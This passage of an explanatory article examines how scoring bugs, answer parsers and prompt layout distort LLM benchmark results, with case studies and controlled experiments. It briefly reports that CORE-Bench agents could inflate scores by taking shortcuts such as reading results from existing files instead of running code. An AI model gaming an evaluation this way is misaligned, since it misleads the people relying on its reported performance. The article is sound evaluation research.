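To test the diagnosis, Hugging Face cut the saved replies at the first line break and recomputed the scores. Models with higher leaderboard averages then tended to score higher on DROP, as expected. Because the replies were otherwise unchanged, this is good evidence that the extra text had lowered the scores. The re-scoring could not restore the missing digits of decimal answers, because generation had stopped before the models wrote them.

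A full repair required the models to generate new replies. In 10% of cases the answer was a decimal and the model had written the beginning correctly. Of the other replies, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Hugging Face would have had to rerun more than half of the examples, and its last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. EleutherAI's harness also followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so the benchmark itself needed a new scoring program. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until a new program was available.

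A smaller error affected GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems added to the leaderboard at the same time. The user Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why some scores were rising sharply, and a maintainer replied that a bug had lowered the results of about 150 models and that the team was rerunning them.

### MATH-Hard and the retirement of the leaderboard

A second version of the leaderboard started in June 2024 with harder benchmarks, including MATH-Hard, the 1,324 most difficult problems from a collection of high-school and university mathematics. Five solved examples showed the model how to end its reply: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program searched for this wording, used the algebra software SymPy to convert the answer into a mathematical expression, and compared that expression with the answer key.

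Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of how all three steps could fail. Math-Verify is the answer reader that replaced the old program.

| Step that failed | Answer | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | No answer found | 5 |
| Converting it | `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, inside the required sentence | 0 | The full equation |
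| Comparing it | 0.333333 against 1/3 | Different | Equal |

The equation is the most troubling of the three because the model followed the instructions exactly, but the program kept only the zero on the right-hand side.

In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), probably because answers in those subjects are often sets or matrices. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and the old program couldn't extract it. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. The top four models in the overall ranking stayed the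 same, but many others rose 200 places or more.

Because the rescoring changed only the answer reader, the low scores can be traced to the old one. Hugging Face doesn't report how often the new reader accepts a wrong answer. Such mistakes could account for some of the 4.66 points, but they are unlikely to explain a tripled score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares answer readers, applying three search rules to the same saved replies from the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K questions. The scores were 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%. The best rule took the last number in the reply, and the worst searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

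On 14 March 2025, four weeks after Hugging Face published the repaired mathematics scores, its employee burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was retired and recommended a list of other leaderboards. Hugging Face has archived the retired leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models.

### Tuning a model to a format

The leaderboard's maintainers had known about the unread answers for months and defended the rule. In the September 2024 thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes pointed out that the model's answers were correct. A maintainer replied that good models should be able to copy the format of the examples, since users often need data in a particular layout. The maintainer added that the rule shows "when models overfit specific formats", meaning that training on one style of answer has left them unable to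 switch to another.

A month later the user ChuckMcSneed made the same complaint in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. This time the maintainers said that too much instruction tuning was causing models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 to lose their ability to follow examples, but that they were also considering a looser format.

The maintainers were right that format matters to users who need a fixed layout, but the leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score. Publishing one score for correct answers and another for answers in the required format would have shown the two abilities separately.

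These threads concern models tuned to formats other than the leaderboard's. A developer could also gain points without improving a model's mathematics by training it on the exact answer sentence, line breaks and separators that a harness uses. The maintainers don't name anyone who did this. Participants in a 2026 competition on linguistics puzzles did adapt their systems to the scorer, though not necessarily by retraining a model. The scorer compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could make every later answer in a task count as wrong. According to *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), 34 teams wrote programs to extract the answers from their models' replies, and many added format instructions for each type of task. Having the model reason in writing first, another common technique, lowered scores on average, partly because it made the answers harder to extract, and none of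 the six best teams kept it.

The organizers also tested leading models without such preparation. Better parsing of the same replies raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 points and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, while models whose replies were already clean gained nothing. The raw scores therefore partly reflected whether a model happened to use the expected layout.

### Scoring errors found since 2025

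CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work in many steps, can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In late 2025 the benchmark's developers reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest level. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model with different agent software, Claude Code, and got 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Carlini also found grading errors, and that the score rose to 95% after the developers corrected them. The change in agent software accounted for about 36 points of the increase, and the grading corrections for about 17. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows the original 77.78% with the corrected figure beside it.

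One grading error came from a rule meant to be lenient. The developers had reproduced each paper three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the program rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered "96.12" when the program expected "96.124991…". The developers regraded eight tasks in total and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

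Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later searched the agents' logs more thoroughly and found errors in 15 tasks. In one, the answer key contained the word "True" as text, so the scoring program rejected the logical value True. Scoring errors had made some agents look worse than they were. The team also found 20 tasks in which agents could inflate their scores by taking a shortcut, such as reading a result from an existing file instead of running the code. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, remains in use, and the best agent solves all 39 of its tasks.

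A leaderboard for knowledge about Taiwan had an error that mostly raised scores. Its rules required models to put their chosen letter inside `\boxed{}`, but if a reply contained no box, the scoring program searched the text for an option letter and counted that instead. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* that the program therefore scored models that ignored the format more leniently than models that followed it. One model that used the box on 6% of examination questions ranked two places above another that used it on 95%. When Huang and colleagues applied the strict rule to every model on 14 October 2026, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 by more than ten points. The median change was −2.4 points.

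Strict reading can distort scores too. The Taiwanese model Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B used the box on only 32% of the examination questions. It scored 16.5% under strict reading and 47.9% under a lenient search of its replies. The leaderboard now shows both scores for every model.

An earlier version of Huang and colleagues' prompt mistakenly illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series for numbering items. Mistral-Large-675B followed the example, answering with characters from that series instead of A to D, and scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. Converting its answers to letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%. When Huang and colleagues removed the character and reran the model, it scored 83.9%, the highest in the group. This close match leaves little room for another explanation. The same prompt affected only 17 of Qwen3.8-27B's 60,389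 replies, so adjusting every model's score by the same number of points could not have corrected the ranking.

Repairs can also introduce a new distortion. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about Australian clinical policy, at first required free-text answers to match the key exactly, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. Its developers replaced the affected questions with lists of options and ran every model again. Scores without the policy text in the prompt rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. But the lists also raised the chance of a lucky guess on those questions from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. The increase therefore combines correct answers that exact matching had rejected with answers that the new format made easier.

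### Why only some errors come to light

Case reports can firmly establish the cause of an error, especially when somebody fixes one thing and rescores the same replies, but they are poor evidence of how common such errors are, because people mostly investigate scores that look wrong. LLaMA's MMLU score was far below Meta's figure, DROP scores were near zero for most models, and Qwen's mathematics scores were much lower than Alibaba had reported. An error that lowered every model's score by three points would have attracted much less attention.

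Errors that raise scores are probably even less likely to be noticed, since few developers will complain about a score that is too high. The Kaitchup's *MMLU-Pro Has an Answer Leak (and It’s Just Whitespace)* describes a possible case in a widely used successor to MMLU. In some subjects, a stray space came before the correct option but not the wrong ones. A model could in principle pick the answer by its spacing, though The Kaitchup shows only two such questions and doesn't measure whether any model benefited.

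Low scores can also make grading errors hard to notice. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, so wrongly rejected answers were rare and easy to mistake for ordinary failures. The errors became visible only when agents became good enough to give correct answers in forms that nobody had anticipated. Anthropic advises suspecting the task when a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts. It also describes several misconfigured tasks that the evaluation group METR found in its own benchmark. Agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grading required a higher one, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

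A better estimate of how common errors are requires checking all kinds of questions, including those no one has complained about. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) describes a method for finding flawed questions at scale, because checking MMLU's roughly 14,000 by hand would be very expensive. The flaws include grading programs that reject "4.00" when the key is "4", and Stanford (2025) mentions a benchmark that rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the key was "$5". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the faulty FrontierMath problems raised scores across the board but left the ranking similar. In contrast, the format errors on the Open LLM Leaderboard had changed the ranking, because they affected only models that wrote their answers in a particular way.

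## Experiments that change one space, separator or layout

Controlled experiments, unlike cases of leaderboard errors, can show how much an ordinary layout change usually matters. Researchers test the same models on the same questions, change one detail of the prompt, and record every result, including small effects.

### The space before the answer letter

*Mind the Gap* compares scoring "D" after a prompt that ends with a space and scoring " D" after a prompt that ends at the colon. The researchers tried both with label scoring on 15 open models, from 2.7 to 72 billion parameters, and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of the MMLU results, in percent:

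| Model | "D" | " D" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | +2.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | +1.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | +1.70 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | +1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | +0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17 | 60.28 | +0.11 |

All 15 models scored higher with " D", but only by 1.0 points on average and 2.5 at most. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed between the two setups. MMLU has so many questions that even Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's gain of 0.29 points, a net of about 41 questions, was significant.

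The change still altered the top of the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen2.5 72B by 0.4 points with "D" and trailed it by 0.6 with " D". A one-point shift can only reorder models that are already close.

The 11-point difference that people quote from the study is the 11.7-point gap reported for one model, Qwen2.5 72B, on one benchmark, HellaSwag. The full results show the same gap for that model on TruthfulQA, where its score went from 63.3% to 75.0%. A large model can therefore be badly affected, but 11 points is a poor estimate of the space's usual effect.

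The small differences on MMLU suggest that a stray space lowers the log-probabilities of the four letters by similar amounts. The researchers also ran a test that works as a control, labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both setups produce the same tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% under both. This is good evidence that the token causes the difference for letters.

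The effect persisted in Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers added five solved examples, put the letters in parentheses, shuffled the options or translated the questions. In Chinese the gap grew to 4.3 points. Another variation put a space before each letter in the list of options, as OLMES recommends, so that the list and the answer used the same token. This did not help this model, which scored 63.25% with " D", slightly below the 63.93% it got without the extra spaces.

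The space mattered more than the order or labels of the options, but much less than putting the options before the question, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 16 to 17 points.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it scored 69.64% with "D" and 70.11% with " D", and the difference was no longer significant. After the model has written out its reasoning, one letter is usually far more probable than the others, so a small shift in their probabilities doesn't change which letter is most probable.

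### Calibration error

The space can affect a model's confidence more than its accuracy. With label scoring, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter after the harness has rescaled the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. The evaluator sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

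ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them its average confidence is 85% and it gets 75% right. On the other 400 its average confidence is 55% and it gets 53% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points.

For Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, moving the space into the answer token lowered the calibration error from 7.40 to 1.74 points, while accuracy rose by only 1.70 points. Testing this model only with "D", without the space, would have made its probabilities look much less trustworthy than they are. Calibration improved for 12 of the 15 models. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose calibration error rose from 3.91 to 4.87 even though it became slightly more accurate. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B had an error of about 20 points with either token, so its poor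 calibration has some other cause.

Other choices in the calculation can matter even more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that the choice of how to normalize the probabilities changed the calibration error by an average of 14.9 points. A published calibration error therefore means little unless the evaluator explains how they computed it.

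### Separators between few-shot examples

A few-shot prompt needs something between one solved example and the next, usually a line break. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators: the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They changed nothing else in the prompt. The MMLU scores of the five instruction-tuned models they tested, in percent:

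| Model | Highest | Lowest | Spread | Mean | Standard deviation | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (`&`) | 18.3 | 39.8 | 3.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (`!`) | 40.1 (`$`) | 25.0 | 49.7 | 5.7 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (`!`) | 30.8 (`?`) | 29.4 | 43.4 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (`!`) | 64.2 (`)`) | 16.1 | 73.7 | 4.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (`@`) | 33.0 (`?`) | 45.6 | 69.3 | 8.8 | 67.1 |

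Su and colleagues give Qwen's spread as 23.5 points, because their summary overlooks its score with the dollar sign.

These effects are much larger than those of the space, but the setup was unusual. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question together in the user's message and used label scoring for the open models. They removed the space before the answer letter, so with "#" as the separator, an example ended in something like "Answer:B#", and the next question followed on the same line. Their best score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 52.0%, whereas the same model scored 67% to 69% in *Mind the Gap* without examples. One likely reason is that *Mind the Gap* starts the model's reply with "Answer:", while Su and colleagues compared the letters at the start of the reply, where a chat model may be about to write a sentence. If the letters all have low probabilities there, a small change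 to the prompt could easily change their order.

The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret. Su and colleagues couldn't access the model's probabilities, so they scored its written replies. Because the harness's filter misread these replies, they wrote a new one that looks for a letter at the start of the reply or after words such as "the answer is". They don't report how many replies the new filter failed to read with each separator. Some of GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread may therefore come from correct answers that the filter missed.

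Most of that spread also comes from two separators. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon. Without these two, its spread is 17.6 points, and 27 of the 30 separators gave scores between 65% and 79%. GPT-4o's spread is nearly three times that of Llama 3.1 70B but only about 1.6 times Gemma's, although Su and colleagues describe it as nearly three times that of the open models. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, comes almost entirely from the question mark. It scored 65.0% with that separator and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the others. On MMLU, the open models' low scores come from more separators, and Gemma's spread would still be 25.4 points without the question mark.

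The larger Llama model was not consistently more robust. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the spread fell from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, but rose from 29.1 to 40.0 on CommonsenseQA.

The full MMLU results from Su and colleagues support a weaker claim than their statement that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. When the three smaller models all get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B leads only if the models get different separators, which would make the comparison unfair.

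Su and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by naming the separator in the prompt's opening line. This raised the average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen and by about 3 points for each of the two Llama models, but scores still varied with the separator. The spread across separators fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points for Qwen but only from 18.3 to 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it rose slightly for the 70B model. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B gained 27.9 points on average. However, the original prompt for that benchmark had no opening line, so part of the gain may come from telling the model that the questions were multiple-choice.

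Another result in the paper's appendix suggests that separators don't always matter so much. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 3B on instruction data, and its MMLU scores then ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 separators. A version trained further with randomly varied separators, which might be expected to make it more robust, had slightly lower scores and a slightly larger spread. The paper gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model never had much of it.

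### Searching for the best and worst layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) did much to popularize reporting a spread of scores with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that generate many layouts with the same meaning by varying the capitals in field names such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing, and the numbering of options. They then looked for the best and worst layouts on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are all now several generations old.

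Testing hundreds of layouts on every question would have been expensive, so their program, FormatSpread, concentrates on the promising ones:

1. It keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
2. It draws a random value for each layout from within that uncertainty and picks the layout with the highest value.
3. It tests this layout on a small batch of questions, updates the estimate, and repeats.
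4. After using half of its budget, it searches for the worst layout in the same way.

With 320 layouts and 51,200 evaluations, this method's estimate was within one point of the true spread. Dividing the evaluations equally among the layouts gave an estimate within four points.

The paper's best-known number is the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, 76 points. With ten randomly chosen layouts per task, the median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 points. In one task, the model had to assign a short passage to one of four categories of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

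Most single changes had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least five points. That share rose to 24% when they required the reply to begin with the expected answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* later argued that much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring methods like these two.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so using the same layout for every model does not make a comparison fair. They compared the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time.

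### Why the largest spread overstates the usual error

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest results, so it tends to grow as researchers add layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 7.5 points from ten layouts.

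Suppose that a model's scores under different templates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model's sensitivity is then fixed, but the expected spread still depends on how many templates somebody tries:

| Templates tried | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Expected spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
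| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

If an evaluator picks one of these templates at random, the score will typically be about 2 points away from the average over all of them. Two evaluators who pick different templates will get scores that differ by 2.3 points on average. Across 100 templates, the same model's scores would have a spread of 10 points. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the spreads were four to five times the standard deviation, which is roughly what one would expect from 30 separators.

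Evaluators don't choose their setups at random. Most separate examples with line breaks, and few would use a question mark. The line break was the best of the 30 separators for Llama 3.1 8B and within 0.2 points of the best for the 70B model. The conventional choice doesn't always work well, though, since Qwen2.5 7B scored 12.6 points lower with the line break than with the exclamation mark.

The maximum spread shows how much a developer could gain by picking a favourable template, or how low a score could fall if an evaluator happened to pick a very bad one. The standard deviation is the better measure of the error in a typical published score.

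### Averaging over templates

If an evaluator runs a benchmark with several templates and averages the results, good and bad luck with the templates partly cancel. For T independently chosen templates and n questions, the part of the average's variance that comes from the choice of templates is

σ²(template) / T + σ²(interaction) / (T × n).

The first term covers templates that raise or lower the model's score across all questions, and the second covers templates that help on some questions and hurt on others. With a single template, adding questions shrinks only the second term, while adding templates shrinks both. If scores from single templates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over nine templates has a standard deviation of 1 point.

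*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, found that the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on single examples, on average, in four models from two families. On some tasks it accounted for more than 70%. One template was rarely the best or worst for every example. *p1* (2026), a paper on finding better prompts automatically, explains that an instruction that helps with one question may hurt with another, so the average scores of different instructions move closer together as the set of questions grows larger and more varied.

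Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much 29 open models gain from reasoning step by step compared with answering directly, averaging each condition over 24 randomly drawn templates. Any two templates gave the same order by gain for 92% to 96% of model pairs on the three main benchmarks, and for 87% on a fourth, where the gains were small. After averaging, at least 95% of the variation in gains between models reflected stable differences rather than the choice of templates.

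The study by Ariel and colleagues also shows a limit of averaging over templates. They obtained the direct answers either by asking for the final answer alone, though many models reasoned anyway, or by writing the start of the answer for the model and stopping it a few words later. Switching between the two reversed the order of about one pair in five. Averaging over templates did not remove this disagreement, because it reduces only errors that vary between templates, not errors they all share.

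*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends using a model's average score across prompt templates to measure its robustness. When a developer is choosing a model for a particular product, it recommends comparing models by their scores on their best templates, since the developer will adapt the prompt to the model anyway. The developer should then retest each model's best template on new questions, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

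### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Tests from 2026 show that some newer models are much less sensitive to layout, but the results vary with the model and the change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. Each figure comes from the most harmful change in its category, so these figures too are closer to worst cases than to typical errors.

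| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding with spaces, line breaks or symbols | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding is the change most like a stray space or an odd separator. It lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the open models' scores by between 5 and 22. Typos lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, but a typo damages the question itself, so the drop is not purely an effect of layout. GPT-5's result for paraphrasing is surprising because paraphrasing barely changed the other models' scores. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might do better with more.

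They also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt rather than from the difficulty of the questions. For some models, the prompt's share was up to half. But they ran each prompt only once, so this share includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found almost no sensitivity to the prompt in models that reason before they answer. Ku gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools, using three very different prompts. One asked for the answer, one described an expert and a detailed method, and one asked for only a single letter. No model's overall score differed significantly between the prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any differences were smaller than 2 points.

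Those two models answered about 98% to 99% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a prompt to make a difference. The two smallest models are more informative because they scored between 57% and 63%. Their scores varied by at most 1.5 points across the three prompts, although at that level of accuracy Ku could not rule out a true difference of 2 points.

*CombEval* (2026) uses a stricter measure on mathematical counting problems, giving a model credit only if it solves both the original problem and a reworded version. For GPT-5.5, this lowered the score by 0.76% compared with the original wording. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash model. Each of these models had similar average scores on the two versions, so comparing averages would have missed the answers that changed.

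A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how a required format will affect its score. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89.3% of a set of hard mathematics problems and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7%, but their scores diverged sharply when the researchers constrained the output format.

Large effects are still easy to find among small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on classification prompts that put the instruction before the text, separated from it, and asked for the answer afterwards. This change lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 47 points on both tests with single-sentence inputs. It made little difference on two benchmarks with longer reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a lone sentence may leave it unclear whether the model should classify the text or continue it, but they did not test this.

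Across ten small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between a model's size and its spread, the gap between its scores on its best and worst prompts. The largest spread belonged to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It was 91.6 points on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones. The model's worst score was therefore at most 8.4%, far below the 50% or so that guessing would give. This suggests that the score was low mainly because the scoring program could not parse many of the model's replies, rather than because the model misjudged the sentences.

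## Experiments that compare log-probability scoring with generated answers

The way a harness reads off the answer can change a score far more than a stray space does. Biderman and colleagues put ARC's Challenge questions to five base models without solved examples, once in the cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt, and once with label scoring after an MMLU-style prompt. The scores, in percent, have 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 3 points either way:

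| Model | Cloze | Label scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | −11.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | −14.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | +22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | +24.6 |

Switching from the cloze format to label scoring raised Mixtral's score by 25 points but lowered Falcon-7B's to about the level of guessing. The contrast is even sharper on ARC-Easy, which contains the questions left out of the Challenge set. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% there in the cloze format and 26.5% with label scoring.

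These results help explain why weak models did better on the 2023 leaderboard's version of MMLU, which scored the text of the options, than under the original code. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's output after the MMLU-style prompt and found that it did not follow the format. The model could pick out most of the correct answers on ARC-Easy but couldn't give its choice as a letter.

The two ARC prompts differ both in whether they list the options and in what is scored. On MMLU, Biderman and colleagues listed the options in both prompts and scored either the option labels or their full text. Compared with scoring the full text, scoring the labels raised Mistral-7B's score by 10.3 points and Mixtral's by 7.4, but lowered GPT-NeoX's by 3.1 and Falcon-7B's by 3.7. The choice between labels and full text therefore affects scores even when the prompt lists all the options, though less than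 the ARC results might suggest.

### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

When small models all score about 25% with label scoring and larger ones score far more, the ability that appears with size may be using the answer letters rather than knowing the subject. Judged by its label scores alone, GPT-NeoX would seem to know no grade-school science, although its cloze score on the easy questions is almost three times the guessing rate.

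Biderman and colleagues consider what might have happened if label scoring had become the standard with GPT-3. Researchers would have seen very low scores from GPT-NeoX and other models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They could have concluded that the Pile was worthless and used a lot of time and compute on the wrong problem.

Five models are too few to show how this depends on size, and here training clearly matters too, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral handles letters far better than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They measured accuracy in two ways:

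- They showed the model the question and its options, asked for the answer, and extracted it from the reply with a pattern search.
- They had another model turn each option into a statement, such as "Silicon most commonly occurs in nature as an oxide." They then counted the question as correct if the true statement had the lowest perplexity.

Small models were often more accurate on the statements than on the prompted questions. As model size increased, accuracy on the statements rose slowly, while prompted accuracy rose steeply and eventually far exceeded it. Prompted accuracy overtook statement accuracy at smaller sizes in instruction-tuned models than in base models, although instruction tuning hardly changed accuracy on the statements. In a control with 51 models, scoring the options by probability after the usual multiple-choice prompt gave a curve similar to the one for written answers.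 The steep rise therefore seems to come from the multiple-choice format, whether the harness scores probabilities or text.

The statement scores are not a reliable measure of what the models know. The perplexities of the two best statements were usually almost equal, so small differences in wording could decide the result. Mixtral scored 57% on ARC in the cloze format and 81% with letters, which also suggests that scoring full answers can underestimate what a strong model knows. Bondielli and colleagues left out reasoning models, and could not separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, which many developers don't disclose.

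A claim that an ability appears at a certain model size is much stronger if it holds under more than one scoring method. If the jump appears only under label scoring, it is safer to conclude that larger models have learned to answer lettered questions, which is a real but narrower improvement.

### Five ways of selecting an answer

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, compared more methods on questions about what a speaker means. The questions covered seven phenomena, including irony, humor, deceit and metaphor, with 20 to 40 questions each. The five methods were:

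- **Free generation:** the model wrote a reply, and the researchers judged by hand whether it gave the intended meaning.
- **Answer-string scoring:** they compared the probabilities of the full options, using several corrections for length and for how common an answer is.
- **Label scoring:** they compared the probabilities of the option labels.
- **Rating:** the model rated each option from 1 to 5, and the option's score was the average rating, weighted by the probability of each number.
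- **Embedding similarity:** they compared the vector that represents the prompt with the vector for each option.

Label scoring gave the best results for three of the four models: OpenAI's text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and Google's FLAN-T5-XL. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best with free generation, and this combination had the highest accuracy in the study. Even answer-string scoring beat label scoring for this model. Ratings and embeddings generally did worse. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models.

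For text-davinci-002, the best method changed from one phenomenon to the next. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a score of 70% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. Nobody can rerun the OpenAI half of the study, since the company has shut down both models. The study does show that a researcher can easily pick a favorable result without meaning to, because there are five defensible methods to choose from and several formulas for some of them.

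### How often the most probable letter differs from the written answer

Two methods can give the same score while disagreeing on many questions, so comparing individual answers is useful. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *My Answer is C* for six chat models from 2023, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They told each model to give only a single letter. They then checked whether the most probable option letter at the start of the reply matched the choice in the complete reply, which they extracted with a specially trained classifier.

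On MMLU, the answer chosen by log-probability differed from the generated answer on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35.3% for the 13B model and 13.2% for the 70B model. For the Mistral models, the rate was between 9.0% and 15.1%. On 414 survey questions about public issues, where models often decline to give an opinion, the rate reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B.

Label scoring and written answers can disagree partly because chat models often begin with something other than a letter, such as "Sure!", which leaves the four answer letters with very little probability. An example in the prompt can also distort the letter probabilities. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a dummy question with the answer "C", label scoring selected C on about 85% of the survey questions, while the written answers were spread much more evenly.

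Refusals also make the two methods disagree. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely when Wang and colleagues scored its written answers. Label scoring still gave it a score, because one of the letters always has the highest probability.

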